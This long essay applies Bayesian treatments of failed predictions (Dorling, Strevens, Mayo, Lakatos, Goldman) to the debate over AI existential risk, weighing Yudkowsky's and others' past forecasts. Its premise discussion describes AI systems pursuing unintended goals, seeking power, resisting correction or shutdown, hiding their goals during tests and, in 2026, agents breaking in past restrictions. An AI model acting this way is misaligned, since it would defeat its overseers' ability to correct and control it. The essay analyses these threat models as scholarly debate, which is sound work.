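Dorling first published this kind of analysis in 1979, using an episode from astronomy. Observations showed that the moon was gradually speeding up, and the French mathematician Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this. Scientists celebrated the result as a triumph. Later the English astronomer John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected calculation no longer matched the observations. Scientists treated this as a minor embarrassment. They kept Newton's theory and gave up the supporting assumption that tidal friction and similar influences were too weak to matter.

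Dorling argues that this was rational, even though it looks like favouritism. He supposes that a scientist of the time was 90% confident in the relevant part of Newton's theory and 60% confident in the assumption. On his figures, the failed prediction lowers confidence in the theory only to 89.7%, but lowers confidence in the assumption to 0.3%. The abstract of the 1979 article, on PhilArchive, describes this as "astonishingly little effect" on confidence in the core of a theory.

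The rule from the worked example would have lowered Newton's theory much further, to 78%. The difference comes from the rival theories. In the worked example, views that reject the core claim make failure just as probable when the assumption is true as when it is false. But nearly all of the serious rivals to Newton's theory had as much trouble with the moon as Newton did. Dorling estimates that only about 2% of the credence a scientist gave to rivals belonged to theories that would produce such an effect. If *r* is that share, the ratio becomes:

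likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ (1 + *r* × *a* / (1 − *a*))

When *r* is 1, this equals 1 − *a*. With Dorling's *r* of 0.02 and *a* of 0.6, it is 0.97, so the failed prediction is barely any evidence against the claim.

Dorling shows that a failed prediction can lower belief more in the claim that started out more credible. If the scientist had started with only 60% confidence in Newton's theory and 90% in the assumption, the theory would still have ended at 56% and the assumption at about 7%. The rivals' lack of a better explanation mattered much more than the starting confidence.

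Dorling contrasts this with Karl Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. Living standards rose, as one would expect under almost any rival theory, so *r* is close to 1 here. Marx also needed to be nearly certain of his supporting assumptions to predict a revolution, so the failure badly damages the theory.

Predictions about AI fall somewhere between these cases. In their 2008 debate, Robin Hanson expected gradual progress and Yudkowsky expected a fast jump. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a post that scores the debate, quotes Yudkowsky's definition of such a jump as one that takes "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". If progress stays gradual, Hanson deserves credit for that and Yudkowsky should lose some. But Hanson also thought that the first AIs of this kind would be uploads, or software copies of human brains, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano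 On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes that machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading. Yudkowsky had imagined a small team with a deep insight. Neither man foresaw chatbots trained on enormous amounts of text, so their arrival shouldn't move anyone far from one man's view to the other's.

It is also easy to compare the core claim with the wrong rival. Paul Christiano, who took over from Hanson as the leading defender of gradual progress, worries about AI too. His view belongs in the second row of the first table, where the core claim is true and the assumption false. Gradual progress therefore favours Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's but does little to show that AI is safe. The relevant rivals to the core claim are views on which AI won't destroy humanity, including those of sceptics who expected AI to stall and were also surprised.

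Even Hanson is an imperfect example of an optimist. The discussion of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* puts his probability of doom below 1% and Yudkowsky's above 99%, but it also notes that many people would regard Hanson's optimistic future as a kind of doom. Another reader objected that the post read things into Hanson's predictions that he wouldn't have accepted. Comparing two views on their predictions requires first establishing what each of them predicted, which is often harder for the view that got less attention.

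### When a miss counts in favour

A failed prediction should sometimes raise belief in the claim behind it. Dorling's best example is the Einstein-de Haas experiment, which tested whether magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The measured effect differed from the predicted one by a factor of two, and nobody could explain why. But Dorling estimates that if there were no such currents, the chance of getting anything like this result was considerably less than one in a thousand. Physicists took the experiment as strong support for the theory, and a later development in quantum mechanics explained the discrepancy. Dorling adds that Marx would have been in a similar position if he had correctly predicted an unlikely revolution and only got the date wrong.

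Forecasts of AI progress can work in the same way. Suppose people who think AI is improving fast are 50% sure of an exact schedule, which turns out to be too quick. The observed pace had a 50% chance if AI is improving fast on some other schedule, and a 10% chance if AI is stagnating. The ratio is then (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1 = 2.5 in favour of fast improvement, even though the schedule was wrong. Something like this applies to *AI 2027*, whose predictions for 2025 came true at about two-thirds of the stated pace.

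This is consistent with the principle that failure must lower a credence if success would have raised it. Someone who heard only that the schedule had failed should have become less confident that AI was improving fast. The details raise that credence because the miss was much smaller than stagnation would have produced, but whether AI is dangerous is a separate question.

### Strevens, his critics and a sceptic about the whole method

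Dorling's method requires a probability for the failure under each combination of claims, and the answer can depend heavily on those numbers. Michael Strevens, a philosopher of science, argued in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) that the standard solution begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution. A failure establishes that the claim and the assumption are not both true, and in his alternative the reader revises both credences on that information alone. If the claim and the assumption are independent, the ratio for the claim is exactly 1 − *a*, so Strevens and Dorling agree about the worked example.

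A failed prediction can provide information beyond the fact that the combination of claim and assumptions is false, and this can change how much it should lower belief in the claim. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman (2005) criticised Strevens on this point, arguing that he relies on a simplification that is far stronger than it appears and that oversimplifies the problem. In the case of AI, people learned that no small team had written a self-improving program by 2010, but they also watched large companies build capable systems from huge amounts of text and computing power, which may itself be good or bad news about danger. Strevens replied the same year that his critics had mischaracterised the proposal. He said he had meant to isolate the part of a failure's effect that comes from refuting the combination, and had not claimed that this was the only part.

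If that is the aim, a reader can combine the two treatments by starting from 1 − *a* and then adjusting for whatever else the outcome revealed, which again requires the probabilities that Dorling uses. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, a later comparison of the two treatments, favors Dorling's.

Some philosophers think that neither treatment solves Duhem's problem. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, calls the lunar case "Dorling's homework problem" and notes that swapping the theory and the assumption in every probability Dorling assigns, including the probabilities of the failure, puts the blame on the theory. The calculation shows how a person with certain beliefs should divide the blame, but not whether those beliefs are well founded. She especially objects to the figure of 0.3% for the assumption about tidal friction, because the failure by itself gave nobody positive grounds for thinking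 that tidal friction was responsible. In her view, it showed only that nobody had tested the assumption severely enough to rule it out as the source of the error. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) argues along related lines for judging assumptions by how well they have survived their own tests, and claims that this works as well as the Bayesian approach. Hartmann (2024) doubts that Dorling's reconstruction would have impressed the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, but still defends Bayesian methods as a guide to scientific reasoning.

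Mayo is right that the starting numbers have to come from outside the arithmetic. But the arithmetic still shows that arguments about failed AI predictions should focus on the supporting assumption. A critic who wants a failure to count heavily against the claim needs evidence that the assumption was sound, while a defender who blames the assumption needs evidence against it besides the failure itself.

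### Whose credence goes into the rule

In the rule, *a* is the credence of the person revising their belief. Suppose a prominent forecaster was 90% sure of an assumption and a reader was only ever 30% sure of it. When the prediction fails, the reader should use a ratio of 0.7, not the forecaster's 0.1. The forecaster's overconfidence may also reduce the reader's trust in the forecaster, but that is a separate effect.

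The rule uses a person's credence in the assumption from before the outcome was known. After a failure, it is convenient for the claim's defenders to remember having doubted the assumption all along, and Mayo remarks that imagining how strongly one would have believed something before observing it is "no mean feat". What people wrote at the time is the best check. Someone who spent 2015 telling people that a sudden jump was almost inevitable can't now give 30% as their earlier credence in one. Once an assumption has turned out to be false, critics can also be tempted to exaggerate how essential it was to the claim.

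### Several failures from one mistake

When several failed predictions depend on the same assumption, the failures after the first may add no evidence against the core claim. Long lists of failures look damning partly because it is natural to count each item as new evidence. The reader in the earlier example had 50% confidence in the core claim and 30% in the assumption. If the two together imply three predictions and all three fail, the first failure has a ratio of 0.7 and lowers the core claim to 41%. It also rules out the combination of core claim and assumption. If the core claim is still true, the assumption is false, and the next two failures are no more surprising than they would be if the core claim were false. Their ratios are therefore 1, and the core claim stays at 41%. Counting each failure as new evidence would instead give 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34, and lower the core claim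 to 26%.

Three failures would justify 26% if each came from a different, independent assumption held at 30%. Most real lists of failures fall in between, because their assumptions overlap. Yudkowsky's two early forecasts, of nanotechnology by 2010 and of his own team's AI around the same time, plausibly share the assumption that technology in general was about to speed up, so together they probably count as more than one failure but less than two. The AI Futures Project distrusted its own higher grades for much the same reason.

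The rule doesn't work one failure at a time, because it assumes that the core claim and the assumption are independent. After the first failure they no longer are, since the reader now knows that they can't both be true. Applying the rule again with the reader's new 18% credence in the assumption, and so a ratio of 0.82, would wrongly take the core claim to 37%. Dorling faces the same problem with a pair of conflicting physics experiments, and deals with it by going back to the original credences and treating both results as a single piece of evidence.

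The same discount applies to successful predictions. Someone who correctly predicted ten benchmark scores by assuming that AI would improve quickly has mostly been right about that one assumption.

### When the claim and the assumption are connected

Independence can also be missing from the start. *What are the odds?* (2025) gives an example from estimates of AI risk, using a model in which catastrophe requires four layers of protection to fail, each with a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones have failed. Multiplying the four chances of failure gives a risk of 6.25%. But one layer is alignment and another is oversight, and some methods of oversight rely on aligned AI, so they fail if alignment fails. If those methods accounted for half of oversight's chance of success, oversight would hold only 25% of the time once alignment had failed, and the risk would be 9.4%.

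For a failed prediction, the corrected rule uses the credence the reader would have in the assumption if the core claim were true, instead of their overall credence in the assumption. Suppose a reader again has 50% credence in the core claim and 30% in the assumption, but thinks the assumption is 50% likely if the core claim is true and only 10% likely if it is false. The ratio is now 0.5 instead of 0.7, and credence in the core claim falls to 33% instead of 41%. If the 50% and 10% were swapped, the ratio would be 0.9 and credence in the core claim would fall only to 47%.

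This makes a large difference for fast takeoff. A reader whose belief rested on the classic arguments for AI risk, and who saw no other route to catastrophe, would have thought a sudden jump almost certain if the core claim was true. For that reader the ratio is close to zero, so if AI far more capable than people arrived gradually, the reader would lose nearly all of their original credence, however strong a version of the core claim they began with. A reader who thinks AI could take control just as well after decades of steady improvement would hardly need to lower their credence.

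## Which claims does the case for AI risk depend on?

How much a failed prediction damages the core claim depends on what the case for that claim rests on. Most versions of the case share four premises:

1. People will build AI that is more capable than they are at nearly everything that brings power, such as planning, science, hacking and persuasion.
2. That AI will tend to have goals its makers did not intend.
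3. Such goals will give it reason to seek power and resist correction, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach once somebody has switched the AI off.
4. It could succeed before people corrected it.

None of these premises includes a year, a speed or the size of a company. But people need reasons to believe each premise, and most of the failed or disputed claims were first offered as such reasons.

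The argument needs all four premises, so its probability is the product of theirs, with each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. If all four get the same probability, each needs about 56% for a 10% risk, 84% for even odds, and 99.75% for a 99% risk. If a failed claim cuts the probability of one premise by a fifth, it cuts the total by a fifth. A 10% risk would fall to 8%, which is still serious, but a 99% risk would fall to 79% and no longer be nearly certain.

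| Disputed claim | Premise it supported | What could support the premise without it |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives by a certain year | 1 | Continued progress at any pace |
| A small team with little computing power can build it | 1 and 4 | Large companies building AI they don't fully understand |
| Human values are hard to convey to an AI | 2 | The difficulty of making an AI act on values it can describe |
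| Coherence arguments | 3 | The usefulness of power for most goals |
| Fast takeoff | 4 | AI that hides its goals, or that people rely on too much to switch off |

A missed date for powerful AI weakens the case for AI risk less than other kinds of failed prediction do. It counts against premise 1 only for someone who thought powerful AI would come soon or not at all. A later arrival also gives people more time to work on safety, which should lower the risk a little.

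The idea that a small team could build a dangerous AI supported two premises. If a few programmers could write one in a basement, premise 1 wouldn't require a large industry, and nobody else would know there was anything to correct. In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued for this idea mostly from biology. A person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte, and the brain seemed to him fairly simple compared with a computer operating system. He thought a small difference in design separates humans from chimpanzees, and that evolution, itself a simple process, had produced the human mind.

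In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel finds it quite plausible that about ten million lines of code could be enough to match a person's abilities. But the code might need enormous computing power to do anything, in which case computing power would be the main obstacle, no matter how skilled the programmers were.

Not all of Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) relied on the basement picture. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, called "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms" probably the fastest route to general AI. He contrasted it with the way engineers build autopilot software, where they need guarantees about what the system will do. So by 2013 someone at MIRI could expect general AI to come from somewhere other than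 the basement team and still worry about the risk. A kluge makes premise 2 more likely, because nobody designed it to be safe.

### Coherence arguments

Yudkowsky's 2016 introduction to AI risk prominently featured a coherence argument, which supports premise 3. Imagine an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it holds C, it will pay a penny to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It then has what it started with, minus three pennies. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences contain no such cycles, and meet a few similar conditions, behaves as if it gave every outcome a number and chose the option with the highest average. Supporters reasoned that a powerful AI wouldn't waste resources, so it would act like a maximizer of something, and a maximizer of nearly anything benefits from power.

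Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the theorem rules out very little, and Richard Ngo and Eric Drexler made similar objections. The theorem doesn't restrict what the outcomes can be, so a machine that spins on the spot all day is a perfect maximizer if a day of spinning is the outcome with the highest number. An AI can therefore be consistent without seeking power. Garfinkel knows at least one prominent researcher who changed their mind because of the objection, and says people seldom make coherence arguments any more.

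One of Yudkowsky's defenders answers that Yudkowsky never offered the theorem as enough by itself, and that the argument's force comes from competition. Companies want AI that gets results efficiently, and such an AI has few circular preferences. This is a better argument because it is about the systems companies have reason to build. But it is an economic argument, and companies might also pay for AI that stops when told to. Premise 3 can still be defended this way, but nobody can now claim that it follows from a theorem.

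### Fast takeoff

In the classic arguments that Garfinkel criticises, fast takeoff supports premise 4. The first system to make the jump would have a chance of gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to overpower everyone else. If the jump took only a few days, people would have no time to react and would not have had the chance to learn from the misbehaviour of slightly weaker systems. No other AI would be strong enough to hold the first one back.

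Many researchers no longer find the arguments for a sudden jump compelling. Even if better arguments exist now, Garfinkel denies that they can justify Yudkowsky's earlier confidence. If Yudkowsky's case in the early 2010s depended on a poorly supported jump, his 50% estimate was too high at the time. Garfinkel is criticising Yudkowsky's judgement, and people can still use the later arguments.

Yudkowsky's defenders dispute that the argument depended on fast takeoff. One of them, who puts the chance of doom above 50%, couldn't recall any text that called it necessary. The same defender doubted that it matters much whether AI takes a week or four years to go from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability, and thought most people in the field expected something in that range. A transition of twenty years or more might make a difference, but hardly anyone in the field expected one.

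It is also too early to rule out the jump. When Hanson brought up growth of twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky answered that this sounded right only for the final stretch, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected "some number of years" of work to bring the AI to a critical point first, so gradual progress before that point is consistent with his forecast.

The defence about the texts isn't very convincing. A writer can rely on a claim without calling it necessary, as a presentation does when it opens with fast takeoff and builds on it. The remark about four years is stronger, because premise 4 requires only that AI gain power faster than people can correct it, and a government can easily spend four years on a single law. But four years would also give engineers many chances to catch a misbehaving system and retrain it. Anyone who expects them to fail needs a further reason,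 for example that the AI would hide its goals during tests, or that companies in a race wouldn't stop to fix it. Those reasons may be good, but people can doubt them, and a jump of a few days would have made those doubts irrelevant. Without the jump, it is much harder to be nearly certain of premise 4, though it is still easy to defend the claim that the risk is serious.

### Human values

The argument about human values concerns premise 2. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an imaginary person who wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building. A device that grants exactly this wish could throw her out of the building. The wish left out nearly everything the person cared about, including her survival.

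Language models usually respond to what a person means, even when the request leaves part of it unstated. Someone who asked OpenAI's GPT-4 how to rescue their mother didn't have to add that she should survive. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that MIRI should therefore think it somewhat easier to give AI the goals its makers intend.

Barnett's argument starts from two ways an instruction can go wrong. It may fail to capture what the person wants, or whoever receives it may not want to obey. To solve the first problem, people need a source they can consult that reliably tells good outcomes from bad ones. An AI that privately understands human values isn't enough, because it might lie or keep quiet. But GPT-4 gave sensible answers to moral questions when people asked, and Barnett expected its successors soon to judge outcomes about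 as well as an ordinary person. If so, engineers would have most of a solution to the first problem, though they would still have to make an AI care about the answers. Barnett did not accuse MIRI of predicting that AI would never understand human values.

He then collected evidence that MIRI had expected both problems to be hard. Nate Soares, who led MIRI, wrote in a 2016 paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year, Soares described the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as a picture of AI, and the first difficulty he named was that the goal Mickey gave the broom left out other things Mickey cared about.

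Yudkowsky replied in the discussion of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting a goal into the AI's preferences, and that the complexity of human values matters because complicated goals are harder and more dangerous to put there than simple ones. He later added a preface to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that the essay was not about what AI can't understand. Barnett complained that Yudkowsky was answering a claim that Barnett's post had explicitly disowned.

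Older texts support Yudkowsky's account of what he thought was hardest. In an early paper on what a well-designed AI should aim for, he wrote that the part about what people want "isn't the hardest part of the problem". An old summary of the 2007 essay, which MinibearRex reposted in *SEQ RERUN The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, says that a powerful being "must share your entire decision criterion", and sharing a criterion means more than knowing it. These texts don't show that Yudkowsky or Soares thought working out what people want was easy.

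Rob Bensinger, a long-time colleague of Yudkowsky at MIRI, explained why an AI might learn human values without adopting them. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry will make mistakes that training can correct, but an AI with the wrong goal may not make any. Suppose the builders want an AI that makes as many diamonds as possible, but they get one whose goal is to calculate digits of pi. If it has worked out that making diamonds will serve this goal, it will make them just as well, so training has nothing to correct.

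One reader objected that an AI's trainers decide what to penalise, so training can penalise bad conduct as strongly as false beliefs. That is true of conduct the trainers can see and judge, but Bensinger's example is about two motives behind the same conduct. Other readers asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. The commenter VojtaKovarik, who shares MIRI's view, thought that current models do care about people's preferences but doubted that powerful AI under heavy pressure would. He said he would change his mind somewhat if companies could, without adding separate filters, make models that users couldn't trick into breaking their rules.

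Commenters also disagreed about how useful GPT-4's answers are. One compared consulting it to phoning a stranger to ask what is good, which is easy to arrange but does nothing to make a superintelligence safe. Others replied that a stranger would be slower than the AI and know little about the decision, whereas engineers could build a language model into the AI. That might help, but the engineers would still need a way to make the AI act on the model's answers.

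Bensinger, of MIRI, acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good with language this early, before it could match people in general science, and that this had changed some of their views. He also thought MIRI should have been more explicit about the importance of "inner alignment", roughly the problem of getting an AI to adopt the intended goal at all. Yudkowsky saw a small reason for hope in the possibility that language models would be at the centre of AI. But he thought this was far outweighed by the bad news that AI had come from deep learning, because nobody can see clearly how such systems work.

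Barnett is right about one part of premise 2. Everyone in the discussion agreed that a superintelligence would understand people. Barnett and several readers were asking what weaker systems could do first, while people still had time to use them. On that question, events went better than MIRI had expected. One reviewer of the post thought the wider community had changed its mind too, recalling that in 2007 people thought it would be impossible to extract even approximate human values safely. A year later, Barnett restated his case as a criticism of the clearest failed expectation in the dispute, the belief, common around 2015, that an AI would pursue a slightly flawed goal with rigid literalness.

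How much the failure should lower someone's confidence in premise 2 depends on how much that confidence rested on the expectation. Soares has long held that most of the difficulty is in pointing a powerful AI at any goal at all. Someone who agreed with him before the failure has lost only a small part of their case, while someone who believed in AI risk because of the broom example has lost much more.

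Barnett also has reasons for doubting the core claim that don't depend on MIRI's record. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he expects AIs with unintended goals to campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade with people, because cooperation would serve them better than force. This objection to premise 3 is more plausible if progress is gradual. An AI has reason to trade as long as people own things it can't simply take, but very soon after a sudden jump it would be able to take them.

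### Lakatos on when a theory may change

The move from "AI won't do what we mean" to "AI will know what we mean and not care" looks to a critic like moving the goalposts. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought such moves were legitimate in science only under certain conditions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, he judged series of related theories, which he called research programmes, as a whole. The theories in a programme share a hard core of central claims that its supporters refuse to give up. When a prediction fails, they revise the supporting assumptions around that core, which are called the protective belt.

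Copernicus's followers were right to keep his theory before astronomers could confirm one of its main predictions. If the earth moves round the sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year. Copernicus published in 1543, but astronomers didn't detect the shift until 1838, when their instruments were good enough.

Lakatos thought there were limits to how much revision was acceptable. A programme is progressive if its new versions make predictions that neither its rivals nor common sense would suggest, and some of those predictions come true. For example, Halley used Newton's theory to predict when a comet he had observed in 1682 would return, and it reappeared on schedule in 1758. A programme is degenerating if it yields no new predictions, or only ones that keep failing. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose followers expected the first socialist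 revolution in the most industrially developed society. When it happened in industrially backward Russia, they explained why only after the fact.

For AI risk, the four premises are a natural hard core, and the five disputed claims belong to the protective belt. Replacing fast takeoff with gradual progress gave the programme a new prediction, that weaker AI systems would get round restrictions in small ways before stronger ones did so in dangerous ways. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 fit this prediction, but they are only a modest success for the programme. Lakatos wanted predictions that would surprise the other side, and people who regard AI as unreliable software also expected it to break rules sometimes.

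Yudkowsky distinguished between knowing what good conduct is and caring about it years before GPT-4, so he didn't invent the distinction to explain GPT-4 away. It also implies that models able to describe good conduct perfectly will still act against it in some situations, which people can test. The claim would be much harder to test if Yudkowsky's supporters expected the bad conduct only once AI was too powerful to stop.

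Lakatos offered advice about which research programmes scientists should keep working on. He allowed that a degenerating programme can recover, so any verdict on it is provisional. His rules don't cover how strongly to believe a programme's central claims, which he called its hard core. A researcher who sensibly decides to protect those claims should still believe them a little less when a prediction fails.

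### Three tests for a peripheral claim

Once a claim has failed, its supporters have an obvious motive for calling it peripheral. Three questions make it possible to check:

- Did they present it as a premise when they argued for the core claim?
- If it had come true, would they have cited it as support?
- Did their stated confidence in the core claim fall when it failed?

A claim is peripheral if the answer to the first two questions is no. By that standard, fast takeoff was not peripheral to the classic argument. Writers put it near the beginning, and they would very likely have mentioned a sudden jump in AI's abilities if one had occurred. It can still be peripheral for Paul Christiano, who expects gradual progress but worries about AI risk anyway.

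It is less clear whether the case for AI risk depends on the literal-minded AI of the broom story. Soares presented it as one source of danger and said that other sources mattered more. But if GPT-4 had flooded rooms whenever someone asked it to fill a cauldron, people at MIRI would very probably have cited that as evidence of risk, so they can't consistently give no weight to its sensible behavior. The case depends least on arrival dates, since few people argued that AI would be dangerous because it would come by 2010.

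The question about confidence is harder to use. A drop in someone's confidence shows that the claim mattered to them, but if their confidence didn't drop, the claim may have been peripheral, they may have ignored bad news, or other evidence may have outweighed it. Yudkowsky went from about 50% to nearly 100% during a decade in which AI progress looked less and less like the basement scenario. His view of deep learning could explain the increase, if he also thinks a hand-written AI would have been comparatively safe. His early plans to write one suggest that he does, at least if the right people wrote it. He also doesn't accept that the prediction of a fast takeoff has failed, so he would see no reason to lower his confidence because of it. A reader who thinks a fast takeoff has become less likely can't give the same reason for staying confident.

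### Robust or rationalised

Someone who keeps the same conclusion while the arguments for it change may have found a truth that several good arguments support, or may be looking for reasons to go on believing it. Lakatos's work on mathematics includes an innocent example. Euler conjectured that in any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a cube this is 8 − 12 + 6. Critics can find a counterexample to one step in a proof of the conjecture that isn't a counterexample to the conjecture itself, and mathematicians then look for a better step. Nobody suspects them of rationalising, because anyone can pick up another solid and count. (The formula did turn out to need restrictions, since it fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame.)

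Nobody can check the core claim in that way before the event. Its credibility comes from the arguments and from trust in the people who make them, so when an argument fails, confidence in the claim should drop and stay lower until something else justifies raising it. The more easily people would have found a replacement argument even if the claim were false, the less that argument should raise confidence.

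Suppose a reader's credence in a claim drops from 50% to 20% when an argument for it fails, and then committed believers produce a new argument that looks just as good. They might manage this 90% of the time if the claim is true and 70% if it is false, so the new argument raises the reader's credence only to 24%. For people with no attachment to the conclusion, the figures might be 60% and 20%, and the reader's credence would rise to 43%.

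Some of the present arguments look independent in this sense. The distinction between knowing and caring is older than the failure it helps to explain, and Geoffrey Hinton became worried after a career building neural networks. But Garfinkel points out that the people who spend years on AI risk may be those who already found it convincing. He also suspects that one of the more recent arguments, which Yudkowsky put near the top of his list of central difficulties in 2022, might not work either.

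It is difficult for people to tell which of the two they are doing, because they have to rely on memory. The reviewer who thought the community had changed its mind since 2007 wrote in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he could easily list his changes of mind from his teens but struggled to recall major ones from his twenties and thirties, and he suspected that others have the same trouble. If they do, what they wrote before GPT-4 is better evidence of what their case depended on than what they now remember believing.

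These changes leave the case for a serious risk mostly intact, since it never needed more than moderate confidence in each premise, but they undermine the case for near-certainty. A sudden jump and a mathematical theorem would have left little room for doubt, but the arguments that replaced them depend on how companies will behave and what training does to an AI's motives. Someone who was nearly certain because of the old arguments and is just as certain now needs to explain where the extra confidence came from.

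## Does a person's record matter if you can judge the arguments yourself?

A failed prediction can count against the case for AI risk even if none of the case's premises depended on it, as with Yudkowsky's forecast about nanotechnology, because it can reduce trust in the forecaster. This matters less to readers who can judge more of the case themselves.

### When the argument replaces the arguer

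Yudkowsky argued for this kind of independence long before anyone used it to defend him. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), he imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. Arthur, a listener, gives the geologist's claim a 90% probability and the boy's 10%. Both then present full technical arguments. Arthur knows enough to follow them, checks the references, and finds the arguments equally good, so the geologist now has at most a small advantage.

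An expert's belief is indirect evidence. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments persuade experts. Someone who hasn't seen the arguments can infer from the expert's belief that they probably exist, but someone who has seen them learns little more from that belief.

Yudkowsky compares this to a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time while it is on. If all you know is that it's night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it's also night changes nothing. Statisticians say that the sprinkler "screens off" the night. For arguments and experts, the equivalent is:

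P(claim is true, given the argument and the expert's belief) = P(claim is true, given the argument)

If the equation holds exactly, an expert's failed predictions give the reader no reason to change their mind either, since they only affect how much the expert's belief counts as evidence.

It rarely holds exactly, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. A good authority is more likely to know about evidence on the other side, and judging a single step may take intuitions that come from thirty years of experience. He would trust a statement about probability slightly more from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote extensively on the subject, than from himself. (He adds that he once found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, and there the algebra mattered more than the reputation.)

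Another problem, a commenter called Robin pointed out, is that the arguments people present are often only a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky himself said his advice fails for global warming, where so many observations are relevant that people who try to check the evidence themselves will do even worse than those who try to decide which authority to trust.

Readers can check some parts of the case for AI risk themselves, but for other parts, as with global warming, they mostly have to rely on experts. Anyone can think about whether power is useful for most goals, but outsiders will find it much harder to judge what training does to an AI's motives, or whether engineers would catch a system that hides them. Suppose a reader independently gives 80% to each of the premises about capability and power-seeking, and accepts a trusted expert's 95% for each of the premises about unintended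 goals and escaping correction. Multiplying the four gives 58%, so the core claim looks likely. If the reader then stops trusting the expert and guesses 50% for each of the last two premises, the result is 16%, which is still a serious risk but no longer a likely one. A reader who could judge all four premises would have had no reason to change their estimate after losing trust in the expert.

Readers may also overestimate their ability to judge an argument. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, writing seventeen years later, observed that one flaw can ruin an argument and that a partial check may miss it. Popular cranks do well with audiences who wrongly believe they can follow the technical details. Someone convinced by the case for AI risk, or by a neat refutation of it, could be making the same mistake.

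### How a novice chooses between experts

People who can't check an argument have to decide whom to believe. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two ways to do this when experts disagree: assess the issue yourself, or assess the experts. It calls the first extremely unpromising, because experts have a large advantage from their training. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes the second way and lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use:

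- the arguments the experts give, including how well they answer each other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their past record

A novice can learn something from a debate without being able to judge its content. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps failing to, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that this sign can mislead, since a practised debater can seem well informed. It is often easier to find out whether an expert has an interest in the conclusion. He cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

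Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the novice's best evidence, but the novice would seem to need the same expertise to check that record. He answers that a question can be hard to answer at one time and easy at another. In 2001, only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Someone who is repeatedly right about such questions in advance must have some special knowledge, especially if there were too many possible answers for lucky guessing.

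This works well for forecasts of AI progress. Few people in 2021 could judge whether an AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025, but anyone can now look up the answer. It doesn't work for the core claim, because if that came true, nobody would be alive to check. A good record on AI progress therefore helps a novice decide whom to trust about the danger only if judging the danger takes the same ability as forecasting progress.

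*The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015), a blog essay, half-jokingly suggests finding the economists who believed people had settled the Americas before the Clovis culture, back when that was a fringe view, and investing in whatever company they recommend. If there is a general skill of sorting good ideas from bad ones, it should show up in more than one field. But the economists may instead have believed in early settlement because they like fringe views, in which case their stock tips could be terrible. Yudkowsky's forecast about nanotechnology is more relevant to AI than archaeology is to the stock market, since the nanotechnology and AI questions both involve judging how soon a new technology could kill everyone.

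### Two failures and two successes

We can calculate how quickly a record should change someone's trust. Suppose an adviser who makes confident predictions is either well calibrated, so that 90% of them come true, or overconfident, so that only 30% do. At first, both possibilities seem equally likely.

Then two predictions fail. If the adviser is calibrated, each prediction had a 10% chance of failing, so the chance that both would fail was 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If the adviser is overconfident, it was 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The chance that the adviser is calibrated is now 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.49), or 2%.

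If the next two predictions come true, the adviser recovers only partly:

| Record | Chance that the adviser is calibrated | Chance that the next confident prediction comes true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% |
| Two failures | 2% | 31% |
| Two failures and two successes | 16% | 39% |
| Two failures and four successes | 62% | 67% |

Failures count for more than successes here because each failure is seven times as probable from an overconfident adviser, while each success is only three times as probable from a calibrated one. Giving failures more weight is reasonable when people claim to be nearly certain. If the adviser had said 60% each time, two failures would not have been surprising.

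The calculation assumes that the reader has seen the adviser's whole record, not just a critic's list of failures, and that the two failures were separate mistakes.

### What remains when a witness loses credibility

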